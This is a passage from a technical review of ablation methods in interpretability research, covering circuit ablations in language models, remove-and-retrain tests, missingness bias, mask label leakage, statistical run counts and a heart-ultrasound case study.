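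For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers scored every part of the model with a fast approximation of the effect of changing it, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random set of the same size and mix of parts. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single neurons.

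| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each example's parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks mostly passed the usual test of necessity, because removing them did more harm than removing random parts. But removing the circuit for addition hurt performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that any task needs. If removing these shared parts harms addition, that doesn't show they are specific to addition.

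Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but circuits for different examples had few neurons in common. They also failed on the task with Mary and John, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. The researchers tried features from a sparse autoencoder in one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

These findings don't depend much on what the researchers substituted for the removed parts. When they repeated the experiments with mean ablation, the losses of accuracy correlated with those from zero ablation at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.86 for neurons. This is compatible with the large differences that Li and Janson found, because two methods can rank removals similarly by harm even if they give very different estimates of how much harm each does. Li and Subramani also removed sets of parts that they had chosen beforehand, so they didn't test whether choosing the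 parts by zero ablation or by mean ablation would have produced the same sets.

The method for choosing the parts mattered far more. When the researchers scored the heads and MLP blocks with a different approximation, the two circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts. Under the original method, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

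## Why an ablation can give the wrong answer

Researchers have to replace whatever they remove, and inside language models the choice of substitute strongly affected the measured damage. In images, the usual substitutes are black, grey or blurred patches, which can lower a model's accuracy even when they cover nothing the model uses. Other faults hide a cue that the model does rely on.

### Unfamiliar inputs

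If a model does badly on a photograph with most of the pixels missing, it may have needed those pixels, or the photograph may be too unlike its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 77% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 64%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

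Hooker and colleagues built retraining into a method called *ROAR* (remove and retrain). They designed it to test how well saliency maps rank an image's pixels:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each version, and test them on images altered in the same way.
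4. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels, for comparison.

If a map identifies the important pixels, removing them should do more harm than removing random ones. Three common kinds of map failed this test on all three collections of photographs.

Retraining adds damaged images to the training data, but the resulting accuracy is that of a new model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. This matters in their demonstration on artificial data, where only four of the 16 features carried information about the label and all 16 shared a source of noise. The researchers removed the 12 uninformative features first. A fixed linear model got worse fairly quickly, while retrained models stayed accurate until they began removing the informative features.

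The fixed model's drop correctly showed that the model relied on the 12 features, although Hooker and colleagues treat it as a false alarm because those features carry no information about the label. A model can use a feature that predicts nothing by itself to remove noise from another feature. Suppose one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. A linear model fitted to all 16 features does something similar. The retrained test showed that a new model could do without the 12 features, since it can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another.

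A drop in performance after retraining suggests that the original model relied on the removed content, unless training went badly or the alteration destroyed something else. If the original model had ignored that content, it would work equally well on the altered data, so retraining should produce a model at least as good.

The shape of the removed area also affects the result. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of the area of bird photographs and retrained the model. Accuracy was 62% when they removed scattered random pixels and 5% when they removed a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels look alike, so the pixels left after a scattered removal can provide information about the missing ones.

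Song and colleagues also blurred saliency maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it makes the removed pixels clump together. Blurring lowered retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as a better score under ROAR. The right control for a solid mask is therefore another solid mask of the same size and shape.

### Missingness bias

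Filler can also push a model towards particular answers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect *missingness bias* in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out random squares of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 increasingly answered "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". Its answers also changed quickly when they blacked out the least relevant squares first, even though removing those should make little difference.

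The bias can make explanations based on ablation unreliable. LIME, a popular explanation method, scores each region of an image by switching regions off and recording how the model's output changes. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different colours filling the switched-off regions. For the ResNet-50, the regions LIME picked out with different colours agreed barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

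In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (March 2026), Sridhar, Xue and Wong describe a vision transformer they trained to recognise tumours in brain scans. When they masked parts of a scan outside the tumour, the model tended to switch to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. This still happened when they did not mask the central squares, where tumours were most likely to be. An experimenter could easily have concluded that the model was using the masked regions to detect the tumour.

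To measure the shift, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model gives each answer on masked and unmasked inputs. If *p* is an answer's share on unmasked inputs and *q* is its share on masked ones, then:

Missingness bias = sum over all answers of q × ln(q ÷ p)

Suppose a model answers "tumour" for 50% of unmasked scans and 20% of masked ones. The bias is 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.19. If masking doesn't change the shares, the bias is 0.

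This measure has two weaknesses. It uses only totals, so if equal numbers of scans flip in each direction, the result is 0 however many answers are wrong. It also counts some reasonable changes as bias. The researchers mask random squares, which sometimes hide the tumour, and "healthy" is then an understandable answer.

Their correction, *MCal*, leaves the model as it is and adjusts its output scores. Each adjusted score is a weighted sum of the original scores plus a constant. The researchers choose the weights and constants so that the adjusted answer for a masked input matches the model's answer for the unmasked one, and fit a separate correction for each level of masking. On eight medical data sets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on masked inputs did. A single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining.

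With two possible answers, MCal has only six adjustable numbers. It can offset a general lean towards "healthy", but it can't recover information about a tumour that the mask hides. However, it is fitted to keep the original answer even when the mask has removed the evidence, so it might also shrink a drop that reflects real reliance. Researchers who use it should report the uncorrected results as well.

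Jain and colleagues avoid filler by using a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches. They leave some patches out, and the model's mix of answers stays close to normal.

### When the mask reveals the label

Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Researchers mask the object in every picture and retrain. The new network can still get every answer right, because the mask is where the object was.

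Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and also measure the problem in real data. They used saliency maps to make masks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, then trained a network on the masks alone, with no image pixels. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. High accuracy after masking and retraining is therefore poor evidence that the removed pixels were unimportant.

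A mask can leak the label only if its shape or position varies with the label. The lung-shaped holes in *Mask of Truth* can leak it because they follow each patient's anatomy, unlike a black square in the same place on every image. A simple check is to train a classifier on the masks alone. If the classifier beats guessing, the masks carry information that a retrained network could use.

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by making the mask hard to find. They fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. When they used a constant filler, ranking saliency methods by removing the most important pixels first gave a ranking almost uncorrelated (−0.01) with the one from removing the least important first. With the new filler, the correlation was 0.61.

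Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, so their method, *ROAD* (remove and debias), skips retraining. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD as a check against leakage. But ROAD still has the problem with blurred maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

A mask can leak information even when nobody designed it to. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies explanation methods that train two networks together. For each case, a *selector* chooses which features to keep, and a *predictor* predicts the outcome from those features, with the others set to a fixed value such as 0. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the selector for each feature it keeps.

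Their theorem concerns a feature that affects the outcome only through the range its value falls in, such as a temperature that matters only by being above or below some threshold. The selector should keep this feature in every case. But the two networks can get a better training score if the selector hides the feature whenever its value falls in one particular range. The predictor can then treat the blank as a sign of that range, so the predictions are just as accurate and the selector keeps fewer features.

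In one of their examples, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. Suppose six of ten days are warm enough, and the penalty is 0.1 for each feature kept.

| What the selector does | Days it keeps the temperature | Correct predictions | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the temperature | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Hides it on warm days | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |

In the second row, the predictor has learned that a blank means sales. Anyone reading the selector's choices would conclude that temperature mattered on only four days, although it decided the outcome on all ten.

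Ellinson and colleagues also show that such a solution can hide the feature at least as often as its value falls in the most common range, which is 60% of the time here. They prove that this solution exists, but not that training will find it. In their experiments, however, an existing method called INVASE came very close to such a solution. The sign of one feature in their artificial data determined which formula produced the outcome, and positive and negative values were equally common. INVASE marked that feature as important in only about 51% of cases.

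The researchers' own method replaces hidden values with random draws from the data, so the predictor has no fixed blank value to recognise. In a typical run, the method marked the feature as important in every case. However, drawing each value separately can produce unusual combinations that a predictor might still learn to spot.

### Incomplete removal and redundant cues

Sometimes the alteration leaves part of the cue behind. The experimenter may then wrongly conclude from a fixed-model test that the model doesn't use the cue, or from a retrained test that some other cue is enough, as with the shuffled text that kept traces of word order. Strengthening the alteration in steps can expose the problem, as can training a model to recover the supposedly missing information from the altered data.

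Even complete removal can have little effect if another cue carries the same information, as in the two-cue example and with backup components. Tests on the fixed model can then suggest that it uses neither cue, and retraining without one cue can suggest that the original model didn't rely on it.

Sourget and colleagues found a possible case of redundancy in their chest X-ray networks. Their heat maps for an enlarged heart highlighted a pacemaker in one image and the heart in another. If a network uses both when a patient has a pacemaker, covering only the pacemaker might leave the diagnosis unchanged even though the pacemaker contributed to the score. A better test would be to cover each separately, then both together, and to record the score as well as the diagnosis. Hooker and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden fall in accuracy as ROAR removes more of the image, because accuracy may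 not drop until the last redundant feature is removed.

### How many training runs?

Two networks trained on identical data can differ in accuracy simply because they started from different random weights. Before attributing a difference to an ablation, researchers need to know how much accuracy varies between runs. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *D* is the smallest difference worth detecting, a common rule of thumb is:

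Runs per condition ≈ 16 × (s ÷ D)²

This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size D at the usual 5% significance level. If runs vary by 1 percentage point, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4 runs per condition, a 1-point difference 16, and a half-point difference 64. When the calculated number of runs is very small, adding one or two is safer, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s.

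Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, and their 64% had a margin of only 0.13 points. Five runs were probably enough to detect a difference of about half a point. By contrast, in the random-reward experiments on the first mid-training copy of OLMo-2, the standard deviation must have been around 30 points. Detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions would then take nearly 150 runs per condition.

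Training more networks doesn't reduce the error that comes from using a small test set. With 100 test cases and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error from the choice of cases is 4 percentage points.

A fixed-model ablation needs repeated training only if the claim extends beyond that model to all networks trained in the same way, since different runs may produce models that rely on different cues. If the filler is random, researchers should repeat the test with new filler.

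### A study of heart ultrasound

Han and Kim (2026) built many of these checks into one study, *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*. Their two models, a CNN and a transformer, estimate *ejection fraction* from an ultrasound video. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat.

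Researchers often judge such a model by how much its heat map overlaps with an expert's tracing of the ventricle. They compare the overlap with chance, which they usually take to be the share of the picture the ventricle occupies. Han and Kim measured chance by scoring random maps the same way as the real ones. The chance overlap was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the picture. In adults, the CNN's overlap was 4.20 times chance and the transformer's was 3.55 times.

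Those figures compare a heat map with a tracing, so they don't show whether the ventricle affects the estimate. To test that, Han and Kim divided each frame into a 7-by-7 grid. They replaced the squares containing the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound picture, because a black patch would itself be an unusual signal. As a control, they replaced the same number of squares outside the ventricle.

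Dependence = change in estimate from replacing the ventricle − change from replacing the control squares

If replacing the ventricle lowers a model's estimate from 55% to 43%, and replacing the control squares lowers it from 55% to 53%, the model's dependence on the ventricle is 12 − 2 = 10 points. Replacing the ventricle changed the CNN's estimates six times as much as replacing the control squares did, but it changed the transformer's only twice as much. The two models' overlap scores had differed by only 18%.

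An expert's tracing might leave out something the model legitimately uses, so Han and Kim also replaced the area that the heat map highlighted outside the tracing. Only 3% of the transformer's cases and 5% of the CNN's depended on that area but not on the ventricle. Neither replacement had a clear effect in 62% of the transformer's cases and 13% of the CNN's.

Because the filler was random, the researchers ran the procedure twice, with three fresh draws each time. If A and B are the average results for each case in the two batches, then:

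Reliability = covariance of A and B ÷ variance of (A + B) ÷ 2

A value of 1 means the batches agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The results were between 0.90 and 0.98, so the random draw of filler had little influence. But a systematic error caused by the filler would be just as repeatable.

The study also contains an example of incomplete removal. The experts had traced the ventricle in only two frames of each video, so the obvious experiment is to replace it in those two. When Han and Kim did this, the transformer's estimates changed no more than with the control squares, and 95% of cases showed no clear effect from either replacement. The twofold difference appeared only when they replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames. Anyone who had stopped at two frames would have concluded that the model didn't use the ventricle.

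The filler is the study's weak point. Han and Kim took it from outside the ventricle and left out the darkest pixels, although they write that it preserves the local brightness. Blood looks dark on ultrasound, so the filler probably brightened the ventricle more than it did the control squares. The control squares were also scattered at random, while the ventricle is one solid block. These mismatches may explain some of the sixfold difference. The comparison between the CNN and the transformer is safer because both received the same treatment.

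Han and Kim point out that an unchanged estimate shows only that replacing the ventricle made no difference to the output. The ventricle could still play a part in the model's computation if, for example, the model can get equivalent information from the surrounding heart muscle.

They add that a model relying only on the position of the dark area would wrongly count as not using the ventricle. That seems unlikely with the filler they describe, because the dark area would largely disappear.

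When the researchers repeated the CNN tests on children, replacing the ventricle had 3.4 times the effect of the control. They trained the transformer three times but the CNN only once, so the gap between these two models may not hold for CNNs and transformers in general.

### Which conclusions a result permits

*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) notes that the score of a new model trained on part of the input gives only a lower bound on the information available in that part. The same limit applies to the retrained results below.

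| Test and result | Possible explanations | Controls that help separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, accuracy drops | The model relies on the removed content. The altered input is too unfamiliar. The filler pushes the model towards one answer. | Alter an irrelevant area of the same size and shape. Try other fillers. Check which answers become more common. |
| Fixed model, accuracy doesn't drop | The model doesn't rely on the removed content. Another cue makes up for it. Part of the cue remains. The scores changed, but too little to change the answers. | Remove the suspected cues together. Strengthen the removal in steps. Compare scores as well as answers. |
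| Retrained model, accuracy drops | The removed content held information that the new model couldn't replace, and the original model probably relied on it. The alteration damaged something else. Training happened to go worse. | Remove an equal area elsewhere and retrain. Repeat the training enough times to measure the variation. |
| Retrained model, accuracy doesn't drop | The remaining input contains enough information, whether or not the original model used the removed content. Part of the cue remains. The mask reveals the label. | Train a classifier on the masks alone. Strengthen the removal. Test the original model without retraining to find out what it relies on. |
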